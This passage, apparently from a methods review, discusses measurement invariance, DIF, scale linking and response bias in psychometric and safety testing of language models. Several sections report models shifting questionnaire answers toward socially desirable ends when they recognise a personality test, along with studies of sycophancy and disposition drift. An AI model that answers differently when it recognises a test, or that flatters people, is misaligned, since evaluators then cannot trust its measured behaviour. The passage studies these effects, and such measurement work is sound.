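The comparison between 48 closed models and 33 open ones shows how DIF differs from an average gap. The closed models passed 77.6% of the items and the open ones 50.7%, yet no item reached the strict threshold for DIF under any form of matching.

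### What groups of 21 and 11 can show

The odds ratio of 4 in the invented band came from 20 models, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 29. The OpenAI and Anthropic groups contain only 32 models between them. In the most favourable case, half the models in every band pass the item and both groups are spread over the bands in the same proportions. The standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is then roughly

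1 / √(0.5 × 0.5 × (21 × 11)/(21 + 11)) = 0.74

For a single item chosen in advance, the odds ratio would have to exceed about 4.3 to be significant at the 5% level. With a standard correction for testing 398 items, the threshold rises to about 17, which corresponds to pass rates of 20% and 81% at the same trait level. Most HarmBench items are even less informative for these two developers, whose models passed about 87% and 89% of the items. On an item with those pass rates, about four of the 32 models fail.

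Groups of this size can reveal very large item differences among these particular models, but an unflagged item may still work differently for the two developers, because DIF that tripled the odds of passing would usually go unnoticed. The groups are also too small to estimate discrimination separately for each developer with any confidence, and Stewart and colleagues did not attempt it.

The models are not independent either. Four of Anthropic's 11 are Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, each counted both with and without extended reasoning, and the simulated thresholds do not account for models this similar. Using GPT-4o as a judge could also contribute to the flags, because it is an OpenAI model. These problems make the flags weaker evidence about how OpenAI and Anthropic train models in general.

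A researcher can still learn more about a flagged item by rewriting it, which takes little effort with language models. If a difference between developers persists across twenty paraphrases of the request, it probably comes from the subject matter, but if it disappears, the original wording caused it.

### The same items in another language

When researchers translate a test, the groups they compare can be two language versions answered by the same models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) made this comparison for capability tests in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, giving 102 models a mathematics test in 11 languages and 103 models a version of MMLU in seven. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

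A model may do worse in Swahili because it knows less Swahili, which is not DIF. The researchers therefore used as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages. Suppose the anchors are on average 0.8 units harder in Swahili than in English, and another item's difficulty rises from 0.2 to 2.0. The general change accounts for 0.8 of that 1.8-unit rise, and the remaining 1.0 is DIF. The DIF gives a model that would otherwise have a 50% chance of answering the item correctly only a 27% chance.

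On the mathematics test, an average of 48.3% of the remaining items showed significant DIF relative to English, ranging from 34 to 63% across languages. On MMLU the average was 31.8%, and Swahili was highest at 69%. These percentages exclude the anchor items, the most stable quarter of each test, so they overstate the share of items with DIF in the whole test. If none of the anchor items has DIF, the share is about 36% for mathematics and 24% for MMLU.

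Difficulty was still the most stable item property. Agreement between languages on the ranking of the mathematics items, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.53 for 2PL difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Dhar and colleagues tested DIF with the Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination, so some of the apparent shifts in difficulty may be changes in discrimination. A short test built from the most discriminating English items may also work poorly in another language. On MMLU, items chosen with the Rasch model in one language preserved the ranking of new models in another with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for items chosen with the 2PL.

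Translation should change arithmetic problems less than statements about loyalty or modesty, so questionnaires might show more DIF than arithmetic tests. The Chinese and English profiles of nine models collected by Shao and colleagues are consistent with that expectation but do not test it. The models tended to score higher in Chinese than in English on respect for authority, loyalty, purity and social dominance, and lower on fairness, agreeableness and emotional stability. Either the models express different dispositions in the two languages or the translated statements have different intercepts. Comparing scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, and nine models are too few to estimate intercepts and loadings.

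Two findings suggest that the items are partly responsible for the differences between Chinese and English scores. Shao and colleagues found that the differences were concentrated in a subset of items, whereas a change in a trait should affect all the items that measure it, in proportion to their loadings. All nine models also left more items without a valid answer in English (17.2% overall) than in Chinese (9.5%). For Kimi-K2, the rates were 34.1% and 6.5%. Since a score averages only the items a model answered, its Chinese and English scores may be based on different items.

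Some features of each model's responses persist across languages. A classifier trained on the English responses identified which of the nine models had produced a set of Chinese responses up to 78% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. But a model's profile can be recognisable in both languages even if its average level is not comparable between them.

### People and models on one scale

Comparing a model's score with human norms requires scalar invariance between people and models. Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues argue that if invariance fails, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in language models, if they have it at all. Models of the GPT-4 generation mostly failed at the configural level, because their answers did not fit the human factor structure.

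Zhang and Ma ran the most direct tests with newer models, having them answer two Big Five inventories as specific real people. On one inventory, no comparison with the human answers reached metric invariance, even where the five expected groups of items appeared. On the other, every comparison reached partial metric invariance, meaning that fewer than half of the items had significantly different loadings. However, most of these tests excluded items that fell into the wrong group. One test excluded all of the agreeableness items, so it could not support any conclusion about that trait.

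The researchers also tried correcting the models' answers item by item, using part of the human sample. This removed most of the difference in average trait scores, much as correcting the intercepts would, but barely improved the models' predictions of which people would agree with a given item. Corrected answers can therefore match human averages without measuring individuals the way the questionnaire does.

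Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires as real Lithuanian employees, 263 of whom had answered them for an earlier study. They compared human and model loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σλₕλₘ / √(Σλₕ² × Σλₘ²)

where λₕ is an item's loading for people and λₘ its loading for a model. The coefficient is 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional, but it can be high even when they do not correspond. If four items have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for people and 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for a model, the order is completely reversed and φ is still 0.96. The researchers therefore shuffled the items many times to see what values would arise by chance. On the work engagement questionnaire, 10 of the 37 models did no better than the shuffled items.

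For the other 27, the loadings at least partly matched the human pattern, which is weaker than metric invariance, which requires equal loadings. The simulated employees also used less of the response scale than the real ones, with a standard deviation of 0.79 within a respondent's answers, compared with 1.19 for people. Their answers to related items tended to agree too closely, so a simulated group could have a higher omega than the human one. By Sočan's formula, a simulated employee and a real one with the same sum score would then have different expected trait levels even if every intercept and loading matched.

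*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that such tests are irrelevant to how well a model simulates people, because invariance often fails between human cultures too. This is a fair objection to using invariance to measure realism, since a simulation need not resemble one population more closely than real populations resemble each other. But comparing average scores between groups is still unsafe when invariance fails, including when the groups are human cultures.

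All of these tests use personas, so they are weak evidence about models in their default state. Plisiecki and colleagues had their 50 models answer both under a neutral prompt and as a typical human would. Under the neutral prompt, the models disagreed much more about items on mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. Across all the items, the larger this extra disagreement, the more an item's loading tended to fall when the models answered as humans, though the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.22). An item could therefore work alike for people and personas but differently for a model answering as itself. Testing that would require a large group of unrelated models in their default state. Even the 244 models that Zierahn and colleagues tested, many closely related, might be enough only for a scale of five or six items, not a 60-item inventory.

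## Comparing scores across model sizes and versions

Successive generations of a model often take different tests, because researchers replace items that no longer separate the newer models. This makes generations harder to compare than two developers' current models, which can take the same test. Each generation's scores then come from a separately fitted measurement model, so subtracting one set from the other may not show how much the language models changed.

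### Scores without a zero or a unit

The zero point of an IRT scale is arbitrary, and in the 2PL the unit is too, because doubling every θ and b while halving every a leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. Programs usually fix both by setting the mean θ of the models in the sample to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

Suppose a researcher fits one refusal test to 60 models from 2024 and another to 60 models from 2026. Each fit sets its own group's average to 0, even if every model from 2026 is stricter than every model from 2024. A model with θ = 0.5 in either fit is half a standard deviation stricter than its own generation's average. If a 2024 model and a 2026 model both score 0.5, that is no evidence that they are equally strict.

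### Linking two generations

To compare the generations, the researcher needs anchor items that both of them answered. If the anchors work alike in both, a straight line converts the new scale to the old one:

θ(old) = A × θ(new) + B

The same conversion applies to the difficulties, so the anchors reveal A and B. Here are five invented anchors:

| Anchor | Difficulty in the 2024 fit | Difficulty in the 2026 fit |
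|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The old difficulties are 1.2 times as spread out as the new ones, so A = 1.2. The old mean is 0.2 and the new mean is −0.5, so B = 0.2 − 1.2 × (−0.5) = 0.8. A 2026 model with θ = 0.5 is therefore at 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.4 on the old scale, which makes it 0.9 units stricter than the 2024 model that also scored 0.5.

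In *separate calibration*, the researcher fits each generation separately and then converts the results to a common scale. In *joint calibration*, the researcher puts both generations into one table, leaves blanks where a model did not take an item, and estimates a single difficulty and discrimination for each anchor. The two generations can still have different average traits. Joint calibration makes better use of a small sample, but it assumes the anchors have not changed. A cautious researcher could fit the generations separately to check the anchors, then fit them jointly using the anchors that pass.

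Language models offer another way to link tests. A 2024 model with published weights can take the 2026 test without having learned anything in between, which no human test-taker can do.

Suppose developers have trained their newer models specifically to refuse the fifth request, so that its difficulty in the 2026 fit is −0.5 instead of 0.5. This is called *anchor drift*. With A kept at 1.2, B rises from 0.8 to 1.04, and every 2026 model looks 0.24 units stricter because of one item. To find the item responsible, the researcher converts each new difficulty to the old scale and compares it with the old value. Four anchors are 0.24 too high and the fifth is 0.96 too low, so the researcher drops the fifth and recalculates the link.

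The check works only if most of the anchors are sound. If developers had trained on the first four requests but not on the fifth, the fifth would look like the one that had drifted. Statistics for choosing anchors can also disagree. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) used one DIF statistic to choose anchors for a safety scale, then ranked the items with two others. The rankings agreed only weakly (0.36 and 0.24), so it seems wise to report a comparison under more than one set of anchors.

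Even good anchors change slightly in difficulty. If the differences between the converted and old difficulties of 20 anchors have a standard deviation of 0.4, the *link error* is about 0.4/√20 = 0.09. This error shifts all of a generation's scores by the same amount, so testing more models does not reduce it. If each generation's average has a standard error of 0.10, the difference between them has a standard error of √(0.10² + 0.10² + 0.09²) = 0.17. Five successive links would have a combined error of about 0.20 if their errors were independent.

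*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) carries this uncertainty forward by calculating A and B for each of many plausible sets of item parameters, then converting each set with its own A and B. It also drops any anchor whose estimates have not converged.

### A joint scale for capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their equation is a 2PL in which a whole benchmark takes the place of an item:

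score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the full table of models and benchmarks. A model tested on both an old benchmark and a new one links the two, so they left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They set the zero and unit of the scale by giving WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning benchmark from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

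On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and GPT-5, the strongest model at the time, scores 2.65. The score of the best available model rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

Replacing WinoGrande with another reference benchmark made little difference. This result was nearly guaranteed, because a new reference only changes the scale's units, so the check provides no evidence about drift. Dropping benchmarks at random was a harder test. Across 100 random selections, the median yearly rate was 0.54, and most rates were between 0.43 and 0.64. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42.

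Ho and colleagues also looked for something close to anchor drift by checking whether models seem more capable on benchmarks whose results developers publish. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps that large.

A single number describes capability fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted model explained an average of 81% of the variation. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise found that most benchmarks for pre-trained models give strongly correlated ability estimates. Safety benchmarks do not fit this pattern, since scores on HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard correlate at about −0.7. If older models had mostly been tested on HarmBench and newer models on OR-Bench-Hard, a "safety" scale combining the two could show a decline in refusals as an improvement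 in safety.

Anchors are also harder to find for dispositions. A sum has the same correct answer in every model generation, but a developer can change its policy on medical questions, and refusing to discuss a dose might then reflect that policy and no longer indicate how strict the model is in general. Disposition scales are harder to check as well, because no disposition has an established outside measure comparable to the one Ho and colleagues used for capabilities. They compared their capability scores with the length of the tasks that models complete, and the scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length.

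### A trend made of response bias

Researchers can test a small and a large model on identical items and still report a false trend. Suppose three sizes of one model all have a trait of 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, but their bias towards high numbers falls from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.3. The response equation from Meyer and colleagues gives these scores, depending on how many of the items are reverse-keyed:

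| Model | Trait | Bias | No items reversed | A quarter reversed | Half reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 3.45 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Medium | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 3.30 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Large | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.15 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The trait appears to fall with size when only forward-keyed items are used, and to rise when only reverse-keyed items are used. The balanced questionnaire correctly shows no change. Bias fell only weakly with size in the open models that Meyer and colleagues tested, so most real distortions are probably smaller than this one.

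The same arithmetic applies to the Flan-PaLM models, whose median neuroticism fell by 0.37 points on the Big Five Inventory but stayed fairly stable on the IPIP-NEO. Three of the inventory's eight neuroticism statements are reverse-keyed, so a bias towards high numbers raises the score by only a quarter of the bias. The bias would have to fall by about 1.5 points to explain the whole decline, which is hard to believe on a five-point scale. Serapio-García and colleagues also report that agreeableness on the same inventory rose from 3.33 to 3.67 to 3.89 as the models grew. A falling bias could not explain this rise, since it would lower the scores.

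### Comprehension, floors and ceilings

Better comprehension is another candidate. Suppose a model understands a fraction c of the statements and answers the rest at random, for an average of 3. On a balanced questionnaire its expected score is

3 + c(θ − 3)

If three models of increasing size all have a true neuroticism of 2.0 but understand 40%, 70% and 95% of the statements, and their answers to the rest average 3, they will score 2.6, 2.3 and 2.05. Neuroticism then seems to decline with size, although only comprehension has improved. Balanced keying does not prevent this.

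Both Flan-PaLM trends on the Big Five Inventory move away from the midpoint, as the comprehension account predicts. But better comprehension should also have moved neuroticism scores on the IPIP-NEO, so it cannot be the whole explanation unless one questionnaire is much harder to understand than the other. A researcher could test comprehension by instructing each model to answer as an extremely calm person and then as an extremely anxious one. If a small model's scores barely change, its default score does not belong in a comparison across model sizes.

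The limits of the rating scale also create false trends. If the three models in the table all had a trait of 4.5 instead of 3.0, their forward means should be 5.4, 5.1 and 4.8, but no rating can exceed 5, so the first two means are capped at 5. The reverse means are 2.4, 2.1 and 1.8. A balanced questionnaire therefore gives scores of 4.3, 4.45 and 4.5, which appear to show the trait rising even though it is the same in all three models.

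On pass-or-fail tests, steady increases in θ raise the pass rate less and less as it nears 100%. For an item with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0, moving θ from 0 to 1 raises the pass rate from 50% to 73%, while moving it from 3 to 4 raises it from 95% to 98%. Several safety datasets already have pass rates that high. An IRT model treats both increases as one unit of θ, but its estimate of the second rests on very few failures. Including items with a wide range of difficulties helps make estimates more precise. *Item Response Scaling Laws* found much less information per item in HellaSwag and BoolQ, whose items are nearly all equally difficult, than in the more varied ARC Challenge.

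### Does social desirability grow with capability?

The best-known claim about capability and response style is now mostly of historical interest. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire, with either one question or several in each prompt. With more questions in view, the answers moved towards the desirable ends of the scales. These are the average shifts between one and ten questions per prompt, in human standard deviations:

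| Developer | Older or smaller model | Shift | Newer or larger model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | GPT-4 | 1.06 |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | Llama 3 70B | 0.98 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 |

Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and more recent models have more of this bias. The largest difference in the table is between two Llama models of the same size, so size cannot explain it, but test recognition might. GPT-3.5 recognised a personality test from five questions only 45% of the time, about half as often as the newer models. The newer models may have noticed the test more often without being more inclined to look good once they noticed.

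The design is well suited to comparing versions because each shift is a difference within one model, so a constant tendency to choose high numbers cancels out. The results also show why the procedure must stay the same across versions. GPT-4's neuroticism score was 2.87 with one question per prompt and 2.02 with twenty, a larger gap than most of the size trends researchers report.

Later evidence does not show that the shift simply increases with capability. When Okada and colleagues instructed large, medium and small versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 to make a good impression, the size of the resulting shift did not vary consistently with model size. However, instructed faking differs from a spontaneous shift, and no one seems to have repeated the original experiment on current models.

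Model size also predicts sycophancy poorly. *SyPS* (2026) measures how far social cues in a prompt change a model's answers. The largest model tested, Llama 3.3 70B, was the least sensitive to these cues, but sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

### Developers and generations

Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, looked for behavioural patterns that are specific to a developer and persist across its releases. He tested up to 18 models from six developers on 18 dimensions, such as moral sycophancy and overconfidence. Each item is a short passage with a blank, which the model fills by choosing among five options that range from one end of the dimension to the other. A program shuffles the options, so a model's preference for one position should mostly average out.

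Fourteen of the dimensions have a defined fault at one end, and Bosnjakovic ranked five developers on each of these, with 1 meaning the least of the fault. Anthropic had the best average rank (1.64) and Meta the worst (4.50), and the order was fairly consistent across dimensions. Some of that consistency arises because some dimensions measure related faults, including several kinds of sycophancy and two versions of a test for false balance (treating unequal evidence as equal).

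Newer generations also tended to score lower on the faults than their predecessors:

| Change of version | Dimensions on which the newer model scored lower |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | 7 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 8 |
| Grok 3 mini to Grok 4 Fast | 4 of 6 |

Bosnjakovic gives a p-value of 0.00003 for 26 of 30 comparisons, but that calculation treats the comparisons as independent when they come from four pairs of models. If each pair is counted once, four changes in the same direction have a p-value of 0.125. Smaller updates showed no pattern, with lower scores in 12 of 22 comparisons.

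The claim that developers' patterns persist across versions has less support than the ranking itself. The ranks pool each developer's old and new models, so they cannot show that the order stays the same from one generation to the next. Models from one developer can also differ greatly. On deference to authority, Meta's averages ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.3 70B to 2.25 for Llama 3.1 8B, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 1.73 fell within that range. Ranking the developers separately within each generation, using models of similar size, would test whether the order persists.

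Bosnjakovic did not fit an IRT model or test whether each dimension measures one trait, and says the instrument has no formal validation. One of his checks shows why linking matters. He wrote new items for false balance with the scale reversed, and the developers ranked in the same order. But when the new scores were converted to the original direction, OpenAI's average rose from 1.32 to 1.49 and Meta's from 1.67 to 1.88. The two Claude generations differed by only 0.05 on the original items, so testing the older one on those items and the newer one on the new items could easily have reversed their order.

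### Repeated tests of successive releases

Several studies follow releases over time without a latent scale. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) calculated how differently 32 models respond to the same prompts. For 21 of them, the most similar model came from the same family, and the steps between releases were smaller and more alike across families from 2024 to 2026. Measuring these distances does not require a common zero point, but it does not show which disposition changed or in which direction.

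*Feedback Forensics* (2025) tracked 40 traits, such as the use of formal language. For each trait, it found the largest gap between any two models in a family. These gaps averaged 0.26 for three ChatGPT versions and 0.13 for both the Gemini and Anthropic families. The difference fits users' complaints that ChatGPT's personality kept changing.

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. According to the same paper, none of the earlier drift studies it reviews reports the smallest change its test could detect. Chen, Zaharia and Zou came closest. They reported how often a single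 version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 gave a different answer when asked the same question again (2.8% and 7.0%), which is the baseline a difference between versions must exceed before it means much.

There is less evidence about how scores change during training. *The Personality Illusion* compared models before and after alignment training and found higher agreeableness, lower neuroticism and less variable answers afterwards. Better comprehension of the questionnaire could produce much of that pattern. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scored samples of training data along a direction in the model's activations associated with sycophancy. In OLMo 3 7B, the average rose from −0.077 for pre-training text to 0.066 for the preference data used late in training. These averages describe the training data, which may differ from how the model behaved after each stage.

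No published study seems to have formally tested measurement invariance across model sizes or versions for any disposition. Any of the trends above could therefore reflect a change in what the items measure rather than a change in the trait.

### What a claimed trend would need

A researcher who wants to show that caution rises with model size should begin with anchors, even when every model takes the same test. The researcher should test the anchors for DIF between small and large models matched on the trait, and check that the result holds with a different choice of anchors. On a balanced questionnaire, the forward and reverse means for each size help to show what is changing. If both means fall together, the bias towards agreeing is shrinking. If they move towards the midpoint from opposite sides, or away from it, the researcher still has to rule out a change in comprehension.

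Having few independent models is harder to fix. Scores from three sizes in one family will consistently rise or fall with size one time in three by chance. It is better to estimate the trend within each family, using models that a developer released together and trained in the same way, and then compare the families. Pooling every available model would confound size with release date, since the largest models also tend to be recent. A simple sign test would need at least six families, all with trends in the same direction, to reach the 5% level, and even those may share training data.

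The researcher should then test whether the fitted trend predicts models left out of the fit, leaving out a whole family at a time because a close relative of the test model would make the prediction too easy. The trend should do better than guessing the average of the other models. *The One-Word Census* (2026) shows how a plausible trend can fail on later models. It measured how far models' one-word answers depart from the answers most models give. The answers became more conventional over the first nine Claude releases in the sample, with a rank correlation of −0.53 between release order and unconventionality, but became less conventional in the next generation, which includes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.
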